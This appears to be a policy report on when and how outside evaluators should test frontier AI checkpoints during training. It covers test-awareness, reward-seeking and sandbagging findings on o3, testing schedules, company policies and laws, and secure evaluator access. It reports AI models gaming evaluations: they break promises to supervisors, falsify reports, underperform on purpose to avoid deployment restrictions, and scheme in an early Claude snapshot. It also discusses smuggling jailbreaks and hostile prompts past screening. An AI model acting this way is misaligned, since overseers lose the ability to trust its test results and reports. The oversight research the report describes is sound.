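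Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. The version Anthropic gave selected partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5, which was two to three months ahead of the trend. The later version was therefore roughly four or five months of ordinary progress ahead of the earlier one, although not every benchmark covered both. Epoch AI also found that the two versions had confused the public debate. Some people had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, which was roughly true of the early checkpoint.

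Even if an outside evaluator correctly clears an early checkpoint, that finding may not hold for the model the company later uses. A report should at least state which checkpoint the evaluator tested and how much training followed.

#### Awareness of being tested

The clearest figures on tendencies come from OpenAI's o3. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, studied several checkpoints from a part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed at capabilities and came before any safety training. The researchers ran the checkpoints through propensity evaluations developed with Apollo Research and measured how often the model remarked in its written reasoning that it was in an alignment test. The share of samples with such a remark rose from 2% to 20.6% over the period, although the model had not trained on tests of this kind. On capability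 evaluations, which were hard engineering tasks, the share stayed at zero.

The team also counted what it called metagaming, a broader category that covers any reasoning about scoring or oversight that the scenario does not mention. Reasoning about whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its code counts as metagaming, even if the model reaches no conclusion about whether it is in training or in a test. Metagaming rose on both kinds of evaluation. Longer reasoning did not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

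Those counts depend on what the model writes down and on whether the reader understands it. As training went on, the model began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it, which OpenAI noticed only through extensive manual review. An automated search for the word "test" in the late checkpoint's reasoning would have missed some of these references.

#### Reward-seeking

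A model may behave well because it shares its developers' goals, or because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model behaves the same way in both cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates the two motives by changing what the model believes about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

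The team fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In these documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded one style of code, while another party, such as the company's leadership or the users, preferred the opposite style. A second copy was trained on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies wrote in the style their documents described the grader as rewarding, the model was following the grader and not the other party. The team chose fine-tuning over stating in the prompt what the grader rewarded because a capable model might recognise the statement as a test.

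The team applied this to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, again from before any safety training. For each checkpoint, it fine-tuned 36 models, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions, and ran them on 14 coding evaluations. The models' preference for the grader over other parties, averaged over the evaluations, rose from the early to the late checkpoints. Preferences between parties that did not include the grader changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later models had not just become better at absorbing the documents.

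The honesty results are more striking. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. After fine-tuning, the checkpoints broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
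| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before anyone changed its beliefs. A developer who had seen only the 9% rate would have thought the checkpoint with that rate was the more honest of the two. The wide gap also appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

The study has limits that matter to anyone repeating it on other models. The increase was clear on short programming problems and on the promise test, but smaller and less certain on two other evaluations, and Højmark and colleagues do not know why. They also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most cases but did badly with a model trained to please users, which they attribute to how they trained that model. All four checkpoints came from one run of one model, so the results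 cannot show how fast reward-seeking grows in general. Outsiders would also need permission to train copies of each checkpoint, which is much greater access than being able to send it questions.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work by the same group, argues that developers should audit checkpoints for reward-seeking during training, not only after deployment. The o3 figures support this, at least for models trained in a similar way. Testing only the late checkpoint would have shown that it followed the grader, but not that capabilities training had increased this tendency.

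Apollo Research points out that a checkpoint test shows how a model behaves in the evaluators' scenarios, but not whether it behaved that way in the tasks it trained on. If it did, training may have rewarded the behaviour many times. Finding out requires looking at the training records as well. Apollo suggests starting with two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently, and examining only the data from between them.

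### What a clean result is worth

If a model can recognise tests and behaves better in them, a clean result is weaker evidence that it behaves well elsewhere. The more often it recognises tests, the weaker the evidence. For example, a model might misbehave in 5% of the situations it believes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognised none of the tests, the chance that it would get through 100 trials without misbehaving would be only 0.6%. If it recognised 20.6% of them, the chance would still be small, at 1.7%. If it recognised 90%, the chance would be 61%, and the test would be nearly useless.

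On this calculation, 20.6% is not disastrous, but the tenfold rise during part of one training run is worrying. The calculation also understates the problem in two ways. It treats the trials as independent, but a model that recognises one trial by the style of the scenario will probably recognise others written by the same people, so extra trials help less than the calculation implies. And the 20.6% includes only cases in which the model mentioned the test in its reasoning.

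Safety training makes this harder to judge. In the test with falsified logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of o3's capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the released model had become honest or had learned not to write down its thoughts about being graded. Apollo wants to keep earlier checkpoints for cases like this. Evaluators cannot determine from the late capabilities checkpoint what the safety training did, but they can use it to decide what to investigate.

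A model can recognise a test and still misbehave. In the March study, misbehaviour stayed high in many scenarios even as metagaming increased. Sometimes the model wrongly guessed that the test required it to follow harmful instructions. So a tester cannot correct a result just by discarding the samples in which the model mentions being tested, or by assuming that those samples all lean towards good behaviour.

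Capability results can have the same problem, though there is less evidence of it. In one of the scenarios, the model learned that scoring above a certain level would block its deployment. Deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% of samples at the end of capabilities training to 10.8% in the released o3. Most capability tests do not give the model such a clear incentive to underperform. But evaluators who announce that a high score will lead to restrictions create the same incentive, which is a reason to leave that consequence out of the prompt.

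Early checkpoints of o3 produced much less text about being tested than later ones did. A clean test result may therefore be more reliable evidence about an early checkpoint than about a later one. However, a clean result from an early checkpoint may be weaker evidence about the finished model, which will have had more time to learn both the bad behaviour and how to recognise a test.

### How far apart the tests can be

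Developers can space tests by time or by training compute. Compute is the more natural choice in pre-training, where each doubling tends to bring roughly similar improvements. If computing power stays constant, the share of compute used equals the share of time elapsed. If developers test at each doubling, the last four tests fall at 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the run. If they test at each fourfold increase, the last two fall at 25% and 100%, more than two months apart in a 90-day run.

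A developer who wants to act before the model becomes dangerous needs a safety margin, which we can express as a ratio of compute. If the margin is 5, the developer acts when a test finds the ability expected of a fully elicited model trained with a fifth of the compute at which it would become dangerous.

Three things use up this margin:

- *k*, the spacing factor, is the ratio of compute between one test and the next.
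- *r* is the factor by which compute grows while the developer waits for the results.
- *e* is the elicitation gap, expressed as a ratio of compute. If *e* is 3, the tests make a model look as if it had received a third of its training.

The worst case is a checkpoint that only just fails to trigger action. Call the trigger level *T*, measured in compute. Because of the elicitation gap, the checkpoint that looks slightly weaker than *T* has really received almost *e* × *T*. The next test comes when compute has grown by a factor of *k*, at *k* × *e* × *T*. This one does trigger action, but by the time the results arrive the run has reached *r* × *k* × *e* × *T*. That must not exceed *D*, the compute at which the fully elicited model becomes dangerous. Dividing by *T* gives the rule:

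margin = *D* / *T* ≥ *k* × *r* × *e*

In a 90-day run with a test at each doubling, *k* is 2. The developer saves a checkpoint on day 45 and gets the results on day 65, so *r* is 65/45, or about 1.44. If we assume *e* is 3, the margin must be at least 2 × 1.44 × 3, or about 8.7. We can check this against the dates. If the previous checkpoint, from day 22.5, looked like a fully elicited model from day 7.5 and just missed the trigger, the developer learns of the problem on day 65, and 65/7.5 is about 8.7.

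The same wait matters more early in the run, because twenty days are a larger share of the training so far:

| Checkpoint saved | Results arrive | *r* | Margin needed (*k* = 2, *e* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 11.25 | Day 31.25 | 2.78 | 16.7 |
| Day 22.5 | Day 42.5 | 1.89 | 11.3 |
| Day 45 | Day 65 | 1.44 | 8.7 |

A developer that wants a single margin for the whole run has to choose the largest one, unless it is confident that the danger cannot arrive that early. It could also pause training while it waits, which makes *r* equal to 1 but leaves expensive chips idle.

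A twenty-day wait is plausible for a thorough test. In *Early lessons*, written before February 2025, AISI estimated that automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting. It estimated that the most intensive tests, in which experts probe the model by hand, can take several weeks. Testing behind an isolation boundary could take longer.

For the day-45 checkpoint, cutting the wait to ten days would reduce the margin only from 8.7 to 7.3. Testing more often, each time compute grows by a fifth, would alone reduce it to 5.2, and halving the elicitation gap, *e*, to 1.5 would alone reduce it to 4.3. Under these assumptions, outside evaluators would gain more from better elicitation than from faster reports, as long as the extra work does not add too many weeks. But *e* is also the least certain of these numbers. If it were 20, near the upper end of what Davidson and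 colleagues found for single techniques, the margin would be about 58, and the trigger would probably fire on the developer's previous model, before the run began.

The rule sets only how much compute the margin must cover. To use it, the developer has to work out which score corresponds to a model with, for example, an eighth of the compute, usually by testing smaller or earlier models. The developer also has to assume that ability rises steadily with compute. If the ability appears suddenly, the scores may give no warning, even with a large compute margin.

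### Why compute is a poor clock for reinforcement learning

The rule works less well in reinforcement learning, where the most worrying abilities and tendencies often develop. If post-training took the last 10% of a run's compute, a schedule based on doublings would put tests at 12.5%, 25% and 50%, all during pre-training. There would be no test between the start of reinforcement learning and the finished model. Restarting the count when reinforcement learning begins would help, but a doubling from then on has no fixed meaning.

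In pre-training, the model learns from the same broad mixture of text throughout, and each token takes about the same compute to process. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating the model's attempts, and how much the model learns from them varies a great deal. A task that runs for hours uses far more compute per attempt than a short puzzle. Common methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones, so the model learns almost nothing from a task it always or never solves. But when engineers add a new set of tasks, the model may pick up a skill quickly and with little compute. The S-shaped curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted also level off at different heights depending on the training recipe, so the same compute can produce a large gain in one run and hardly any in another.

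Calendar time is no better as a measure of learning, but it stops a developer from going months without a test, and some company policies use it alongside compute for that reason. A developer could also test in response to particular events. *Early lessons* suggests testing when a model passes the previous best on general benchmarks, during training as well as after it. In reinforcement learning, it would make sense to add a test whenever engineers introduce new tools or change what the graders reward. Automated tests that take little compute could run every few days, and an unexpected rise in their scores could prompt a more thorough test.

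It is harder to know what should prompt a test for tendencies. During one part of o3's training, its awareness of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. Over the same period, its rate of misbehaviour in the scenario OpenAI examined most closely, a survey about seeking power, went up and down and ended near where it started. A developer that waited for the misbehaviour rate to move would have seen no reason to test again, even though the model was changing in a way that made all its later test results harder to trust.

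## When do company policies and laws require testing?

Most company policies and laws tie their tests to a model's release or to when the company's own staff start using it. Few require testing a model that is still in training, and none of the five in the table gives an outsider the right to choose a checkpoint. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind rows describe the policy versions quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025).

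| Rule | What triggers an assessment | Does it apply during training? | Must an outsider take part? | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Every 3–6 months; release of a much more capable model; a riskier model in internal use | Only if staff are already using the model | Sometimes, as a reviewer of the company's report | The chief executive and a safety officer decide |
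| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Planned release; a large advance in agents, even if only for internal use; a major change to a model | If OpenAI forecasts severe risk during development | No fixed requirement | Safeguards before release or, at the highest level, during development |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | First outside release; later versions with meaningful new abilities | It may, for example when pre-training ends | No fixed requirement | Mitigation, with a halt if mitigation is not ready |
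| EU Code of Practice | Trigger points that the developer sets; a full assessment before release | Yes, with lighter tests | Yes for full assessments, with exceptions | The developer may proceed only if the risk is acceptable |
| California, SB 53 | Release; internal use, with a report every three months by default | Not explicitly | No, but the developer must disclose any outsiders' role | The developer must follow its own published framework |

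### Anthropic's change from intervals to reports

Anthropic used to have fairly precise rules for when to test its models. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It made a quick preliminary assessment of its models, then a comprehensive one if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. According to METR, that meant either four times the effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.

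The six-month and fourfold intervals were both fairly long. Two 90-day runs fit into six months, and a fourfold spacing would need a safety margin of about 17, given a twenty-day wait in the middle of a run and an elicitation gap of 3. But an auditor with access to Anthropic's records could have checked whether the company had kept to the intervals.

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February and has revised it several times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets no compute interval for testing. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models and any internally deployed model that it judges significantly riskier than those in an earlier report because the model might sabotage the company's work or automate AI research. The reports always cover models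 that carry out large-scale research fully autonomously. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use is significantly riskier.

The 30-day rule is weakened as a check on training because it covers only models in internal deployment, which probably excludes a checkpoint used only in training and tests. The 30 days also start only when Anthropic makes its determination, and it has no deadline for making one. Suppose a model becomes dangerous on day 49 of an 84-day run and staff start using it on day 84. Even if Anthropic recognised the danger on day 84, it could publish its analysis as late as day 114, more than nine weeks after the danger arose.

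Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the company's conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can ask for a review in other cases. Reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They judge the company's reasoning, but the policy does not entitle them to run the model.

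How the first condition applies is already unclear. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold on the basis of expected future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain." Both statements can be true, but the policy defines "highly capable" model by model, so Anthropic could cross the threshold as a company while having no model that makes a review compulsory. Anthropic could resolve this by treating the determination in the filing as sufficient.

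Anthropic said it loosened its commitments because if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. After a bad assessment, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what to do. If they justify going ahead largely by the risks other companies already create, the board and the trust must also approve. Anthropic still commits to delaying development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, though that condition will be hard to meet in a close race.

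In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep. It thought the new reports made Anthropic more transparent, but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Self-reporting is a bigger weakness for unfinished models than for released ones, because nobody outside the company can run an unreleased checkpoint to see whether the company's description is right.

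Anthropic may also do more than its written policy describes. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes sections on a review before internal deployment and on monitoring during training and evaluations. The report also lists, among the limits of its argument, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A report every three to six months could easily miss such a change.

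Anthropic has since delayed a run without any published rule that obviously forced it to. It moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training the next generation. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that no specific incident prompted the decision. This is good evidence that a company can voluntarily delay a run, but weaker evidence of what the same company would do halfway through one, when it has already spent much of the money and a competitor may be close behind.

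### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the rest of the industry

Among the leading companies' policies, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to requiring tests of checkpoints. It mainly covers models that OpenAI plans to release, and also agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance. But if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company will "select an appropriate checkpoint during development" (as quoted by METR) and assess it under the framework.

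Testing depends on a forecast of danger, so a developer that expects none will not select a checkpoint to test and may never find out that it was wrong. Frequent automated tests would reduce this problem.

The framework also tracks only abilities related to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Tests of these abilities could miss a growing tendency to misbehave, like the one during training before the Hugging Face break-in. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's frameworks do include misalignment among their risks.

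If a test shows that a model has reached "High", OpenAI must add safeguards before release and suitable security controls during development. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The "Critical" rule is more useful for checkpoints because it gives a result from the middle of a run immediate consequences.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed going further and requiring a safety case before a frontier reinforcement-learning run could continue. Developers would have to justify continuing, rather than carry on until a test result was bad, and they would most naturally test the checkpoint they planned to continue from. The requirement would also apply during post-training, where testing schedules based on compute work badly.

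However, a safety case is only as reliable as its assumptions, and OpenAI's assumption about internet access failed on 20 September. An outside evaluator could help most by challenging such assumptions, and a rule that let developers approve their own cases would lose much of that benefit. The rule would also have to define "continue". If it required a new case only after a planned stop, a company could avoid the requirement by not planning any stops.

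Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release, and later versions if they have meaningful new abilities. According to the passages METR quotes, the company may also run capability evaluations when pre-training or post-training ends, or on several candidates for a final version. These additional evaluations are optional, and a test at the end of post-training comes after the phase in which the worst tendencies are likely to develop.

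Some companies further from the frontier have made firmer promises. Microsoft assesses its models during pre-training, when pre-training ends and before deployment, and repeats the assessment at least every six months to catch later improvements. Amazon commits to evaluations during training. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Meta begins with a "first checkpoint" and tests further if the model does well enough on it. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison address when or how often to test, so the leading companies could copy workable wording from their competitors. Promising tests during training is probably easier for a company that does not expect its models to come near a dangerous threshold.

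None of this specifies when developers should bring in outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, describing its members' practice, says that developers engage them "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", but it gives no schedule. It adds that outside review of a company's test methods is most useful early, while the company can still change the design. This supports showing evaluators the planned tests before a run starts, which requires no access to the model.

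### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the public across the EU. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details how they can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

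The Code contains the clearest duty to test during training. Under Measure 1.2, as quoted by METR, signatories assess a model across its "entire model lifecycle" and run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute, stage of development or several other criteria. If these evaluations raise concern, the developer must do a broader or deeper assessment. It must also complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and again if it has reason to believe its earlier argument for the model's safety has been seriously undermined.

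The lighter tests need not meet the Code's technical standards for evaluations, which include state-of-the-art elicitation and precautions against sandbagging. Unfinished models need more elicitation than finished ones, so the Code allows weak methods at the stage when they are most misleading. The exemption has a practical reason, because full elicitation at every trigger point could take weeks and occupy much of a company's testing staff. A sensible compromise would be to allow quick tests at most trigger points but require good elicitation at a few, including at least one during reinforcement learning.

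Under Measure 4.2, signatories may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find the systemic risk acceptable. If they can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, they must act before continuing. This comes close to requiring a safety margin, but the developer decides what risk is acceptable and makes the forecast.

Independent evaluators must take part in the full assessments, with exceptions such as when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The Code entitles them to "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that it does not define the word in practical terms. What is appropriate may be best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They propose giving these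 phrases a concrete meaning:

- Best practice would be black-box access, in which evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, along with minimal information about it.
- The state of the art would add some view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to each token, and substantial information.
- More innovative access would include the activations (the numbers a model computes as it works), the ability to fine-tune and comprehensive information.

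Regulators need not adopt this reading of the Code. The choice would affect checkpoints more than finished models. An evaluator with black-box access to a raw pre-training checkpoint could use few-shot prompts, but could not fine-tune it or repeat the reward-seeking tests that Apollo Research and OpenAI ran on o3. A developer working behind an air gap could argue that security makes the lowest level of access "appropriate", and the word does not rule that out.

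### The United States

California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can meet this last requirement by stating that it used none.

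For unreleased models, developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they have told the office about. A twelve-week training run could therefore start and finish between two summaries. A developer could also argue that a model running only in training is not yet in "internal use", as the law puts it. This ambiguity could matter in practice, because the OpenAI research model that led the July break-in was taking a test at the time.

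New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach and leaves developers to set out how they will assess their own models. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. These would make it harder for a company to ignore its own policy, but several training runs could finish between audits, and an auditor could examine an earlier checkpoint only if the developer had kept it.

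California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify models and given developers with a certificate some protection against lawsuits. A certifier could have required tests during training. But certification would have been voluntary, and developers with the most worrying checkpoints would have had the least reason to apply.

At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Associated Press reported at the time that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the accord also advocated steps similar to his company's use of embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Such evaluators could examine a checkpoint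 without waiting for a release to trigger a test, but companies can withdraw from a voluntary accord if a result is inconvenient.

Amodei wants Congress to turn some of this into law. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he would require risk assessments when a developer starts training a new frontier model, when it starts using one internally, and before release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

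An assessment at the start of training has to rely on earlier models because the new one does not exist yet, and an assessment at the start of internal use may come after the run has ended. The most important part of the checkpoint proposal is therefore the power to stop a run if its model crosses a capability threshold without adequate protection. A regulator could use that power only if someone measured the model during training, and it could trust the measurement more if that person did not work for the developer. Anthropic's chief executive, who is arguing for these rules, has a commercial interest in them because they would bind his competitors too, but they would also let an agency stop his own company's runs.

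### When outsiders have received models

In practice, outside testers have usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Charnock and colleagues found that they typically had days rather than weeks to test, with the time ranging from none before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues also saw some improvement, with several recent evaluations allowing longer testing periods and access to models' written reasoning.

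A few outsiders have seen earlier checkpoints. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, included Apollo's results from an early snapshot of the model. Apollo found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing that snapshot, even inside the company. Anthropic attributed many of the findings to the snapshot following harmful instructions in its prompt too readily. It had found this fault in parallel and said it had largely fixed it. The test came early enough for Anthropic to act on the results, but an outsider can't confirm that such a fix worked unless it can run the same tests on the final version.

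UK AISI's work on Claude Mythos Preview went further because the institute could compare two checkpoints itself. OpenAI and Apollo's research on o3 covered more checkpoints and gave Apollo's researchers much deeper access, but OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and the first results appeared in March 2026. Researchers learned a good deal from them about how training changes a model, but the results came too late to affect o3's release.

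The longest recent assessment, METR's study of Anthropic's internal research, relied on records. It lasted about 11 weeks, which NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* dates from mid-August to late October 2026. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR was given benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of how models were progressing and interviews with researchers (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This access was unusually broad, though scores supplied by the company are not the same as tests run by an outsider. The scores could still show how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which was METR's main question.

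The project also shows how far a review can lag behind training. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models had been low as of 15 July. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of this disagreement sixteen weeks after 15 July.

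Over roughly the same period, Anthropic finished training two more models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that training ended in July for "Model 2", in August or September for "Model 3", and in September or October for "Model 4". METR had data on the later models while it worked and may have raised concerns with Anthropic privately before November. But anyone relying on the published review learned its verdict on the July models only after two successors already existed.

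### UK AISI's suggestion

UK AISI proposed something closer to a schedule before February 2025, while it still mostly tested models around their release. It would test at intervals across a model's life cycle, whenever it expected the risk to rise enough to justify a test. The triggers would include a record score on general benchmarks, a significant change to a released system (such as a new tool or a longer context window), and an outside advance that gave users new ways to draw out a model's abilities.

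Only the developer can see when a model in training gets a record benchmark score. AISI would need a standing agreement that the company will report such scores promptly, because the rules in the table do not require companies to report them to an outside evaluator. Testing only after a record score would also miss a model that matches its predecessor on benchmarks but has become more deceptive. An agreement could add tests for tendencies such as deception at fixed points in reinforcement learning, whatever the benchmark scores.

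AISI's tiered approach to testing could keep the burden manageable. Staff start with quick automated tests. If these suggest a relevant increase in ability, staff spend one or two weeks on tailored elicitation and new methods of attack. They run the most intensive tests, which may include studies of how much the model helps people with a task, only after a large jump or a worrying result. AISI warned that nobody yet knows how reliably results in one tier predict results in the next, so a reassuring quick test could wrongly end the process.

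Anthropic is trying out a waiting period that could accommodate the middle tier. Mynavi News reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research into making its successors more capable. During the wait, it may use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. Amodei's proposed law would lengthen the wait to about 60 to 90 days, long enough for AISI's most intensive tests. But Anthropic's 14 days start only after training ends, so they give evaluators no time to influence the run that produced the model.

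## How do evaluators, their tools and their data get inside the boundary?

Suppose a developer follows the SL5 draft and agrees to let an outside team test a checkpoint halfway through reinforcement learning. The team wants to find out how well the model can attack a company network, and whether it lies to users when honesty would mean losing a reward. It brings a scaffold, a simulated company network, and several thousand questions and scenarios, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The team and everything it brings have to cross the isolation boundary.

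Thiergart and colleagues did not write a control for outside evaluators. Their March text and the web copy they updated in June both have 43 controls, so they had probably not added one by then. A developer would have to handle outside evaluators under rules meant for training data, research code and visiting vendors.

### Test questions that look like attacks

All outside data first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Detection software searches it for adversarial content, which in the draft means jailbreaks, adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause model errors), and attempts to poison training data. Data can move inside if it passes and otherwise goes into quarantine.

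The rule applies to anything a model could take as input, whatever its purpose, and explicitly includes evaluation data. Thiergart and colleagues also class adversarial content as malicious code, alongside computer viruses. The team's plain questions about chemistry or software would probably pass the filter, but its jailbreaks are the kind of prompt the filter is meant to stop. If only the items that passed went in, the team would have its mildest prompts and any attacks the filter had missed, and would learn little about how the model handles the rest.

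The draft does offer a way to admit the jailbreaks, because people have to review quarantined data before the developer clears or rejects it. A reviewer could recognise them as a test set and let them in. The wording is not entirely consistent, since another control bars all data that fails screening. The review control makes sense only if a person can overrule the software, but a cautious security officer might still refuse to admit the jailbreaks. Developers may also choose to review only a sample of the quarantined data, large enough to check how well the detector works. That would not help the team, which needs a decision on every prompt.

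A jailbreak in a test set can be identical to an attacker's, so the reviewer has to judge it by where it came from and where it will go. The team could sign its files cryptographically so the reviewer could confirm that nobody had altered them in transit. The developer could then store them where only the checkpoint under test can read them. Thiergart and colleagues worry mostly about hostile text reaching models that check the company's code or do sensitive research, and a jailbreak shown only to a checkpoint in a closed test can do much less damage. The draft doesn't include such an arrangement, but it lets developers set detection thresholds by risk, with the strictest for data such as training sets and infrastructure code, so a developer could add one.

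Attackers would try to exploit any exemption for test data. Someone who broke into the evaluators' network could hide a few hostile instructions among thousands of legitimate ones and let the team carry them in. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommended that developers and evaluators agree on a mandatory assessment of the evaluator's security before any access begins. The framework, which the British defence institute RUSI published with Google's support, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Such an assessment would be worth doing even for a team that has no access to the weights.

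The team should also expect the developer to learn its questions. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary of draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, quotes a call for data centres to monitor the tokens going in and out, which would probably reveal the questions. Under the draft, developers also keep samples of the adversarial content they detect and study them to improve their detectors. Once the developer has the questions, its engineers could train later checkpoints on them, even by accident, and scores on the same test would then improve only because the model had practised. The team can guard against this by holding back some questions for later checkpoints.

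Developers also record which version of the detector screened each file, so that they can rescan old data when detection improves. A rescan could therefore send a test set that reviewers admitted for one checkpoint back to quarantine before the next, and the team could no longer compare the two checkpoints on the same questions.

### Where each test can run

The checkpoint stays in the Weight Enclave, but people and programs elsewhere on the SL5 Network can send it questions through an interface and receive its answers. Only programs that the developer has tested and signed may run in the enclave. Nobody may write code there interactively, so a researcher cannot look at a result and type the next line of analysis. In the wider network, people can run code that has not been through full human review, as long as it stays in a confined physical or virtual machine with few privileges. Thiergart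 and colleagues made this allowance mainly for AI systems that write and run their own research experiments, but a tester's scaffold is a similar sort of program.

This arrangement works well for the attack on the simulated network. The scaffold runs in a confined machine on the wider network and sends the task to the enclave. The model replies with a command, the scaffold runs it and sends back the result, and this repeats, perhaps for hundreds of steps. If the model keeps misusing a badly described tool, the team can rewrite the description and try again the same afternoon. Much of elicitation is repairs like this, so requiring a signature for every change to the scaffold would slow the team down a lot.

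| Test | Where the evaluators' code runs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and few-shot prompts | Wider SL5 Network | Screening of the questions |
| Agent tasks | Confined machines in the wider SL5 Network | Offline copies of tools and targets |
| Fine-tuning | Weight Enclave | Signed code, and screening of the training examples |
| Interpretability (study of the computations inside a model) | Weight Enclave | Signed code, and chips that may block unusual operations |

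A general fine-tuning program would get around much of the ban on interactive coding. The developer would test and sign it once, and the team would then change only the training examples and a few settings, such as the learning rate. However, examples that train the model not to refuse look very much like a poisoning attempt, so they would probably need human review. Two people must also authorise operations on the weights, and at least one of them must hold the highest clearance.

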